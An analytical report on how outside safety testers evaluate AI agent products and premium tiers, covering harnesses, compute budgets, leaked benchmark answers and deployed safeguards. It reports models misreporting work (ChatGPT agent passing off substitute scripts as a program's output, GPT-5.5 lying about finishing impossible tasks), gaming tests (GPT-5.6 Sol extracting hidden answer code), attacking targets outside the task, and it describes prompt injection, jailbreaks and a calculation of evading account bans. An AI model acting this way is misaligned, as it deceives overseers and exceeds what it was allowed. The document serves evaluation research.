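Deep Research runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained specifically for browsing. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and combine information from many websites through training that rewarded good results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a newer model from the o3 family with more tools. It can operate websites in a remote visual browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

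Codex is built for software work, which can go on for hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job eventually fills it. With compaction, the model summarises its work so far and continues in a fresh window. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model that OpenAI trained to work this way, over millions of tokens in a single task (OpenAI, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025). In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can also keep notes from one window to the next and search its earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

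| Part | What it adds | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Facts the model does not know | Turn on the API's search tool |
| Visual browser | Forms, buttons and pages that need clicking | Build one with the API's computer-use tools |
| Code execution | Calculations, data analysis and software tests | Supply a computer and a harness |
| Memory management | Work that outlasts one context window | Turn on compaction, or run Codex itself |
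| Long run times | More steps before the system has to answer | Raise the limits and pay for the tokens |
| Product-specific training | Skill with the product's own tools | Nothing, unless the developer sells the trained model |
| Prompts, site blocks and monitors | The developer's instructions and restrictions | Guess at them |

An agent product's training is the hardest part to copy. A tester could have given the standard o3 a search tool but could not have trained it to browse, as OpenAI did for Deep Research. OpenAI never released ChatGPT agent's model through the API under that name, so a rebuilt version would have to use a different model.

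A rebuilt agent can also be more capable than the original. At launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's terminal download only images and certain datasets. When SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein design program, the agent could not install or run it. The agent wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. OpenAI does not explain why the installation failed, but a tester who gave the model an ordinary computer with internet access might have got further.

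Tools also create new ways to cause harm. A web page can contain hidden instructions for an agent to find private data and send it to an attacker. In OpenAI's tests of this attack, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. Those figures cover the model alone, without the filters and user confirmations that protect the finished product.

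### Deep Research and the leaked answers

OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research on 25 February 2025, 23 days after releasing the product. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cited the delay as one of several cases in which developers had fallen behind on safety reporting. Testers could call the specially trained model from June, when OpenAI released an API version that its *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* describes as the same models that ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, they still had to choose the model's data sources and decide whether to let it run code.

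Deep Research was the first system that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity, the second of four levels in its framework at the time. The company ran it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, with and without web browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* gives these results for the released version:

| Difficulty | No browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, leaks removed |
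|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The gain from browsing on the college and professional challenges was within the margin of error once OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found solutions online. People who solve these challenges often publish their solutions, and in many attempts the model read a crucial step, or even the hidden text itself, on someone's website. With those attempts included, browsing seems to add 36 points on the college challenges and 23 on the professional ones when the model gets 12 attempts.

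Filtering can bias the scores in either direction. A model is more likely to search for help when it is stuck, so removing those attempts may leave too many easy successes and make the score too high. Some of the removed attempts might also have succeeded without the leak, which would make the score too low. Still, nearly all the evidence suggests that leaks are the main reason for the gain.

Browsing is useful to an attacker, who can search for published exploits for a known flaw. But a new target has no published solution to find, so the unfiltered 91% overstates how much browsing would help against one. Even with the leaked solutions included, Deep Research did not reach OpenAI's threshold for High.

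OpenAI wrote or commissioned several biology tests that had never appeared online, and browsing helped a little on some of them. The table also includes published tests and two tests of software and AI research skills.

| Test | No browsing | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (unpublished) | 68% | 72% |
| WMDP, hazardous biology knowledge (published) | 87% | 90% |
| Interview questions for AI researchers, multiple choice (unpublished) | 76% | 78% |
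| ProtocolQA (published) | 27% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (published) | 68% | 68% |

OpenAI also found that browsing helped on 350 unpublished virology questions, because the model could look up useful background online, though it didn't find the answers. The released model scored 55% with browsing, and a research version without the final safety training scored 62%. That 7-point difference between versions is larger than the effect of browsing on any test in the table.

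### ChatGPT agent and the High rating in biology

On 17 July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. As with GPT-5, this was a precaution, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. But OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

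The automated tests showed only small improvements. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models on ProtocolQA, but was still below the median expert's 42%, even with browsing on and refusal training removed. It did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. Browsing helped somewhat on tacit knowledge, but no model passed the experts' 80%.

ProtocolQA also showed how leaked answers can distort a comparison between two models. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for a version of o3 with browsing, which would have put it just above the median expert. After the company did more to remove leaked answers, o3's score fell below that mark.

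SecureBio's tests in the ChatGPT app suggest where the tools did help. Eight of its staff found that the agent performed at about o3's level on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining several sources. They chose ten very difficult biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With o3's 15% success rate on each question, the agent would have had about a 5% chance of getting four or more right, so the result is probably not just luck. However, SecureBio deliberately picked questions that suited a search agent.

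On 15 hard virology questions that did not depend on search in the same way, the agent failed just as o3 had. SecureBio also tried to test it on human pathogens and molecular biology, but the product appeared to change partway through. The agent had been working through a long series of searches and calculations, but it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores dropped below o3's. A tester who had started then would have concluded that the agent was worse than the model it came from.

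OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its answers to knowledge questions at about the level of a subject expert. It did worse on tasks that required it to use tools, such as downloading genomes or running design software, partly because of technical faults.

OpenAI reported ChatGPT agent's cybersecurity results only without browsing, so that the agent could not look up solutions. Its scores were close to o3's. Testing without browsing is a sensible way to measure the model's own skill, but it doesn't show how much the complete product could help an attacker who needs to research a real target.

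### Search across many runs

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that AI systems had collectively solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. With repeated attempts, ChatGPT agent had solved 49% of the 290 at least once, more than any other system, including 14 problems that no other system had solved.

The comparison was uneven because Epoch AI used whatever runs it had. There were 32 runs of GPT-5, 16 of ChatGPT agent, 20 of o4-mini and one of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, plus 58 runs of assorted models. Deep Think's 29% from a single run therefore cannot be compared with the agent's 49% from 16. GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent can be compared at the same number of runs:

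| Runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 |
| 4 | 114 | 117 |
| 8 | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 142 |
| 32 | 134 | – |

A user who asked each question once would have done slightly better with GPT-5, but the agent was ahead after four runs. This may be because a search can find the right paper on one attempt and miss it on the next, so the agent's successes varied more between runs. The extra 16 runs of GPT-5 solved only four more problems, which suggests that more attempts would not have closed the gap.

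According to Epoch AI, web search probably explains most of the 14 unique problems, because some FrontierMath questions require adapting an obscure result. Deep Think could also search, but a single run gave little chance to see the effect.

The number of problems that only one system solved also depends on which other runs are included. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system did, partly because the other runs included many similar models without search. If Epoch AI had added 16 runs of GPT-5 with search, they might also have solved some of the agent's 14 unique problems. Those runs would also have shown how much of the agent's advantage a tester could reproduce with an API model.

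### Memory and cybersecurity in Codex

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts an intermediate model, GPT-5-Codex, at 50%. OpenAI credits much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a task across several context windows. Hacking tools can produce thousands of lines of output, which quickly fill one window, and OpenAI let the model use up to ten per task.

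Outside testers saw much less benefit:

- Irregular found the model about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and one. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and did not make full use of it.
- METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, did try a harness with compaction. It did not find that the model performed significantly better than in its usual one.
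- Apollo Research repeated its longest tests with compaction on. Overall performance improved slightly, but some results got worse.

These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks were different. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had new training, and the text of its system card gives no score with compaction turned off. The jump to 76% could have come more from training than from compaction. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the same model on the same challenges with compaction on and off.

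In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Its predecessor had fallen short of that level two months earlier (OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the two models scored similarly on professional capture-the-flag challenges and that the CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. The new model improved most on simulated network attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight.

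GPT-5.3-Codex did not need all of the product's tools to do this. One scenario required it to get past a firewall using a flaw discovered in 2025, which OpenAI had intended to let it look up. The model found and exploited the flaw without browsing, by probing the service directly. OpenAI does not report matching scores with browsing turned on.

In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex initially found keys or passwords that a logging service in the test environment had exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed the leaks, the model completed one of the scenarios as intended and failed the other.

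Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex command-line tool, with web search, compaction and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. When the agent gave up, the testers told it to continue. For comparison, Irregular ran the two GPT-5.2 models in its own harness.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex, in Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
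| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, the older general-purpose model, matched or beat the newer coding model in all three categories, even though the newer model had the product's full set of tools. It also matched or beat GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI had optimised for the product. Those two performed almost equally in OpenAI's own network scenarios. Of the 11 that both attempted, GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking completed seven. The extra one was a scenario that OpenAI had to patch because it contained an unintended weakness.

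An outsider who tested only the standard GPT-5.2 model would therefore not have underestimated the Codex version by much, if at all. This might not hold for the longest operations, but Irregular has little evidence on those because GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative choice by OpenAI, which acknowledged that it could not be certain the model had reached that level.

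OpenAI delayed API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the rating, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex with Major Agentic Gains* (2026). The delay was probably short, since a month later the system card for the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, referred to the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex "in ChatGPT and the API". Testers can also automate the Codex product itself through its command-line tool, which they could not do with ChatGPT agent.

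### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A system must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while other reports gave 62.7%. Both figures are correct, but they come from different harnesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists them side by side in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

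In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize uses this harness for every developer's models to compare them under the same conditions. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compact the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games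 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its semi-private games, at every level of reasoning effort. The costs below are to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
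| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort levels. With effort held equal, the harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Memory mattered far more than effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra still beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. It was also cheaper to run, because the model did not have to keep working out the same rules.

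Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the standard harness. ARC Prize does not explain the result, but a model with reasoning turned off may work through more of the problem in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

The two harnesses led to a misleading comparison at launch. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its own coverage had done the same. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain from one model to the next but about 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses.

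The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, but the Provider Adapter better reflects the performance users can get, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI states that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and the effect they had on Sol before Astra came out supports this.

Both settings are part of OpenAI's Responses API, so a tester doesn't need an agent product to get the higher score. The tester can't see the model's hidden reasoning but can have OpenAI's system pass it from one request to the next. An evaluation that leaves these settings off can badly underestimate a standard API model, and the product built around it even more. The risk is greatest on tasks with hundreds of steps, such as a simulated network attack, whereas single-question tests have no earlier reasoning to lose.

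## Which of these systems have independent safety testers reached?

Independent safety testers have mainly tested standard models. For premium tiers, the clearest published results are interim findings on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and one biology score for GPT-5.2 Pro. Testers have examined agent products more extensively, especially Codex, because OpenAI lets outsiders run its harness. Five outside groups tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, but none appears to have run GPT-5.5 Pro.

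### Invited testers and public access

An invited tester works under an agreement with the developer, usually before release. The developer can switch off filters, supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and reveal reasoning that it hides from customers. A tester with public access pays for the released system and has to accept its refusals, but can publish without anyone's permission.

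SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a result that testers with only public access would have missed. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. The launch version refused outright. OpenAI had also supplied a "railfree" version, with no filters and no trained refusals, and it set a new record. On most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient to carry out.

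Invitations also come with conditions. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions after their review, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

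Testers also often have little time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and the model often showed awareness of being tested. A tester with three days for the standard model has an obvious reason to skip a slower premium mode.

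### What each tester ran

The table lists the main tests for which testers or developers have published some detail. The entries come from OpenAI's system cards, Google DeepMind's model card for Deep Think and the testers' own reports, including SecureBio's on GPT-5.5 and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A dash means none of these sources gives that detail.

| Tester | System | Configuration | Safeguards | Budget |
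|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions; the later one at extra-high effort on knowledge tests | Biology filters off, trained refusals on | Eight days |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | GPT-5.5 | Launch candidate and a second version | Fewer refusals in the second version | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | Launch candidate and a second version | Fewer refusals in the second version; separate test of safeguards | 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks, 100 million on networks |
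| Irregular | GPT-5.5 | – | – | – |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5 | Version representative of the final model | – | – |
| Unnamed groups | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Deep Think, exact version not given | – | – |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.2 Pro | Pro, means of access not given | Refused about 16% of questions | – |
| SecureBio | ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT app | – | Eight staff, working by hand |
| Irregular | GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex command-line tool with search and compaction | – | Up to 1,000 turns per challenge |
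| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and railfree versions through the API, with raw reasoning | No trained refusals in the railfree version | – |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | With and without the Codex harness; also a railfree version | Filters off; later test of the released safeguards | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated cyber tasks and AI research | – | About 500 samples per version of the main cyber test |
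| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version | – | Three days |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – |

The five groups almost certainly tested the standard GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, but it names Pro whenever it reports its own Pro results, and it doesn't mention Pro in any of its accounts of their tests.

The safeguards column matters because a model may still refuse tasks after its filters are switched off. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's biology filters, but the model refused so many of the protein design tasks that there was little left to analyse. The US Center had a better arrangement for its cyber tests, in which its experts used the launch candidate and switched to a version with fewer refusals whenever it refused. By June, SecureBio had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

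Testers do not always receive the version that users get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration fault.

A model's name is not enough to identify what a tester ran. SecureBio scored the pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about rare expert knowledge. In a later report, it scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for the older model. The difference of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores could come from the released version, a different harness or new scoring, and it is as large as most of the gains that OpenAI has reported for Pro mode. OpenAI also released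 a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while keeping the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so testers need to record which month's version they ran as well as the model's name.

Small changes in wording can have an even larger effect. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cyber tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Anyone comparing Pro with the standard model would have to use identical instructions for both.

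### The two premium tiers that testers reached

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to "a small set of specialist independent groups", which it did not name. The groups chose their own methods. Google had no open-ended expert test of its own for chemical risks, so it relied on these groups to cover chemistry.

When Google released the model in August 2025, the groups had only interim results on weapons-related risks and cybersecurity, and they had not finished testing whether it could deceive its overseers. They found that it planned better than earlier models and sometimes gave specific technical help that an attacker could use, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. These findings broadly agree with Google's own assessment, but with no names, scores or test conditions, outsiders cannot judge how closely they agree.

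In November, Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, but it did not publish the groups' final results with that decision. It again used unnamed outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that they tested an earlier, similar version of that model, and its description of their work does not mention Deep Think mode.

SecureBio's score for GPT-5.2 Pro is easier to interpret because the standard model has a matching score. On World Class Bio, Pro scored 63.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%, excluding the questions each refused. The seven-point gap is about the same as the largest gain OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.5 Pro in biology. SecureBio gives margins of 3.8 points for Pro and 0.8 for the standard model but doesn't explain what they represent. The difference is probably real if they are 95% confidence intervals, but it could plausibly be chance if they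 are standard errors.

GPT-5.2 Pro led OpenAI's standard models on this test until GPT-5.6 Sol passed it in June 2026. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored ten points lower than Pro in April, four months after Pro came out, and GPT-5.4 scored six points lower. Someone who tested only OpenAI's standard models would have waited about six months to see Pro's level of performance, compared with about three and a half months for Deep Think's cyber skills.

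These safety testers seem to have published no results for GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra Pro or Grok 4 Heavy. Technical barriers can hardly explain the lack of results for Astra Pro, because a tester who has an API version of the model could ask for pro mode on the same version and would then need only more time and money.

### Agent products

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without the Codex harness, a comparison that outside groups rarely make. The model scored about 68% on World Class Bio either way. That isn't surprising, because the benchmark tests rare knowledge, and a harness built for long software jobs does little to help with that. A long cyber task would be a better test of what Codex adds.

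OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. METR's main problem was cheating. In its own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. A difference between Codex and a plain harness would be hard to detect in results that depend so heavily on how cheating is scored.

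### How testers can buy more compute themselves

A tester who cannot get a premium tier can still give the standard model more tokens. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, and up to 100 million on simulated networks. Performance was still rising at those limits, so the scores probably understate what the model could do.

One of the networks copies a company's computer system and would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete a 20-hour network, apparently the same one, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes, however many attempts they made.

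AISI ran models at many token budgets to see how scores changed. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the same change increased that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI gives the longest task in the set as 12 hours.

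A small token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. Over the past year, the trend in these task lengths was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last. AISI and Irregular had already argued for larger budgets in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

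Longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed grow roughly as the time a person would take raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so doubling a task's length multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

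In cybersecurity, a larger token budget can make up for much of what a tester loses by not having a premium tier. AISI raised its token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Pro with about ten times the standard model's compute. AISI's extra tokens give an agent more steps, whereas Pro makes parallel attempts at an answer. The agent can use the extra steps well because it can run its attack and see whether it worked.

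Extra tokens help less when a model cannot check its work. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The same is probably true of laboratory protocols, so buying more tokens is a weaker substitute for a premium tier in biology.

The cost depends mainly on the kind of test. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 50 million tokens cost $500 as input and $2,500 as output. Ten attempts that each reach the 100-million-token limit would cost between $10,000 and $50,000, usually nearer the lower figure because an agent uses most of its tokens rereading earlier work. In pro mode, which might use five times as many tokens, the same test could cost $50,000 to $250,000.

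Knowledge tests are much cheaper. Running World Class Bio ten times would cost about $960 in standard mode if Astra uses 20,000 output tokens per answer, and about $4,800 in pro mode if it uses 100,000. Price alone does not explain why so few testers have published such results.

### Which remedies would help most?

The most useful change would be for developers to publish a result for each configuration they sell. OpenAI has already done this on GeneBench-Pro, a set of biology problems with data files to analyse, where it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% at its highest reasoning level and 31.5% with pro mode on. Readers can see from the extra result what the premium tier adds, and the developer can produce it without giving anyone new access.

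Outsiders would still need to check some of these numbers, and small tests may not be precise enough. OpenAI planned to give 50 GeneBench-Pro questions to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Pro's 2.8-point gain would be between one and two of those questions. A single run in each mode could easily miss that gain or show the standard model ahead. Testers would need repeated runs, and preferably more questions.

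Performance curves would put these results in context. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how scores change with reasoning effort instead of giving one number per test, which is a clear improvement on earlier cards. But an effort curve leaves out pro mode unless OpenAI adds it as a separate point. A curve plotted against tokens or dollars could include standard mode, pro mode and repeated attempts, and would show whether Pro does better than spending the same money on the standard model.

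AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each kind of test, the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also working on ways to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower ones. If the predictions are reliable, groups with less money could estimate high-budget results without paying for those runs.

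Research credits would help with long agent tasks, where costs can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they would not help with app-only systems or prevent refusals. For dangerous capability tests, access to a version with fewer refusals is usually more useful than credits, and developers already offer such versions to some vetted users. Longer access would also help, since an invited group could use one more week to repeat its most important tests in pro mode.

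In Apollo's deception tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Repeating these tests in pro mode would be a good place to start. A few hundred requests would probably show whether pro mode's way of choosing answers raises or lowers that rate.

Small teams could fill some of the remaining gaps by testing systems soon after release, as the two researchers who accidentally tested GPT-5.2 Pro proposed. These teams can publish whatever they find, and they can test the safeguards that customers face as well as the model's knowledge. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's public dashboard, which shows its scores for models from nine companies, would be a good place to list premium tiers beside standard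 models.

European rules could make developers open more of these systems to independent testers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including adjustments to test-time compute and tools, and to match the conditions in which people will use the model. With some exceptions, it also calls for them to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market and to matching versions with the fewest safeguards.

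A developer could argue that testers need access only to the standard model because Pro is a setting, not a separate version. That argument is weaker against the part on elicitation. If customers can buy ten times the compute with one setting, a test with that setting off does not match how they will use the model.

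## When do standard tests overstate what users can do?

A standard test overstates what users can do when the tester faces fewer restrictions than they do. Many dangerous capability evaluations run with filters off, on models that rarely refuse, and with as many attempts as the budget allows. A member of the public who makes the same requests may get a refusal, a blocked answer or a closed account. In biology and cybersecurity, this error can be much larger than the few points a premium tier usually adds. A test can instead understate what users vetted by a developer can do, because some of them have versions that refuse far less than the public model.

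### What a model can do and what a user can get

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organisations. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. A high cyber score for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary Fable 5 customers can do.

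Readers can easily miss this difference in published comparisons. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) points out that OpenAI used Mythos scores for some of the comparisons with Anthropic's models in its launch tables, and mentioned this only in a footnote.

A skilled attacker may get more out of a model than an ordinary customer can. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

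A premium tier can also be more cautious than the standard model. On an automated test of text safety, where lower is safer, Google DeepMind scored Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 16.3 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think also did 9.9 points worse at following instructions while staying safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. A tester who used the standard model as a stand-in for Deep Think could have overestimated how readily it would provide information, even while underestimating its knowledge.

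### Monitoring and account bans

A test of the bare model doesn't capture how a deployed product can respond to a user's behaviour over time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect conversations about cybersecurity and a second model to block high-risk answers. Accounts that trigger enough warnings get an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then tighten the filters on an account, suspend it or ban it.

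OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester whose account isn't flagged can therefore get answers to prompts that the model would refuse from a flagged user.

Monitoring matters most when an attacker needs many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each also has a 10% chance of getting the account banned afterwards. An attacker with one account then has this chance of succeeding before a ban:

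0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 34%

Without monitoring, 59 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of success. With monitoring, using three accounts instead of one raises the attacker's chance to 72%, so bans help less if new accounts are easy to open. The 10% detection rate per attempt is only an illustration, since OpenAI does not publish the actual rate. But the calculation shows why a pass@k score can overstate the danger from a monitored product. OpenAI scores GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench by its success in a single attempt, partly because an attacker who succeeds reliably is more likely to evade systems that look for repeated attempts.

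### Do usage limits protect the public?

Google DeepMind counts rate limits among Deep Think's protections. It argues that the limits, combined with its filters and other interventions, make it substantially harder for an attacker to extract harmful information. Building a weapon would take a long time and many exchanges with the model, and each exchange is another chance to detect the attempt. Google also reviews usage afterward, first with an automated system and then with human experts, and a limit on messages gives those reviewers more time.

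How much protection a message limit provides depends on how many messages the task takes. At GPT-6 Pro's limit of 200 messages a week, someone could ask the same question 59 times in about two days if the app let them use the allowance that quickly. Making 59 attempts at a cyberattack that needed 300 exchanges each time would take 17,700 messages, or about 88 weeks. Using ten accounts would cut that to about nine weeks, but would also give OpenAI more chances to detect the activity.

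Message limits in the app do little to restrict users once the same system has an open API, so price, filters and monitoring would have to restrict them instead. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists API limits for its most capable model that start at one million tokens a minute for paying customers and rise to 40 million. If an answer in pro mode uses 100,000 tokens, a customer on the lowest paid tier could buy 200 answers, a week's allowance in the app, in 20 minutes. They would cost about $1,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

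Google had good reason to limit Deep Think at launch, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for weapons-related risks. But the limit also made it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses in Google's safeguards. Google could have kept the limit for the public and lifted it for vetted testers. Uninvited testers would still have faced the limit, though Google would also find them the hardest to tell apart from attackers.

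### One premium answer or several standard attempts?

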